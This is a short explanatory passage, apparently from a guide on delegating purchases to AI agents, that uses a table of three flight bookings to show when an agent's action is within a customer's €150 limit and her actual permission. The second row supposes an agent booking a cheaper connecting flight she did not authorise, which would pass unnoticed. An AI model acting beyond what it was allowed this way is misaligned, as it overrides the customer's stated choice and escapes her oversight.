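| What the agent does | Within the €150 limit? | Did she permit it? |
|---|---|---|
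| Books the direct flight for €128 | Yes | Yes |
| Books the cheapest flight for €79 | Yes | No |
| Books a direct flight for €190 because the price has risen | No | Unclear |

The second row is the dangerous one because the mistake would be hard to detect. The payment is below her limit, so a card company that checked only the amount would see nothing wrong, and the agent's records would show another cheap flight for a customer who always buys them. If she doesn't notice until Friday, the mistaken booking will have become further evidence for the prediction that caused it. To prevent this, her new instruction has to replace the old terms for this trip, so that a ticket with a change in Madrid is no longer authorised.

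In the third row, "even if it costs more" might mean that she no longer cares about the limit, or only that she will pay somewhat more than usual. The agent should ask, because a question takes her a few seconds and a wrong guess could cost her €190. There is no such ambiguity about the €128 ticket. The agent can mention that she could save €49 by changing planes, but it should not make her explain her choice before it books.

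Her booking history remains useful for the next trip. One direct flight is little evidence that she now prefers direct flights, so the agent can go back to booking the cheapest fare if that is her standing instruction. If the agent has only inferred that rule from her bookings, this would be a good time to ask whether she wants the agent to follow it.
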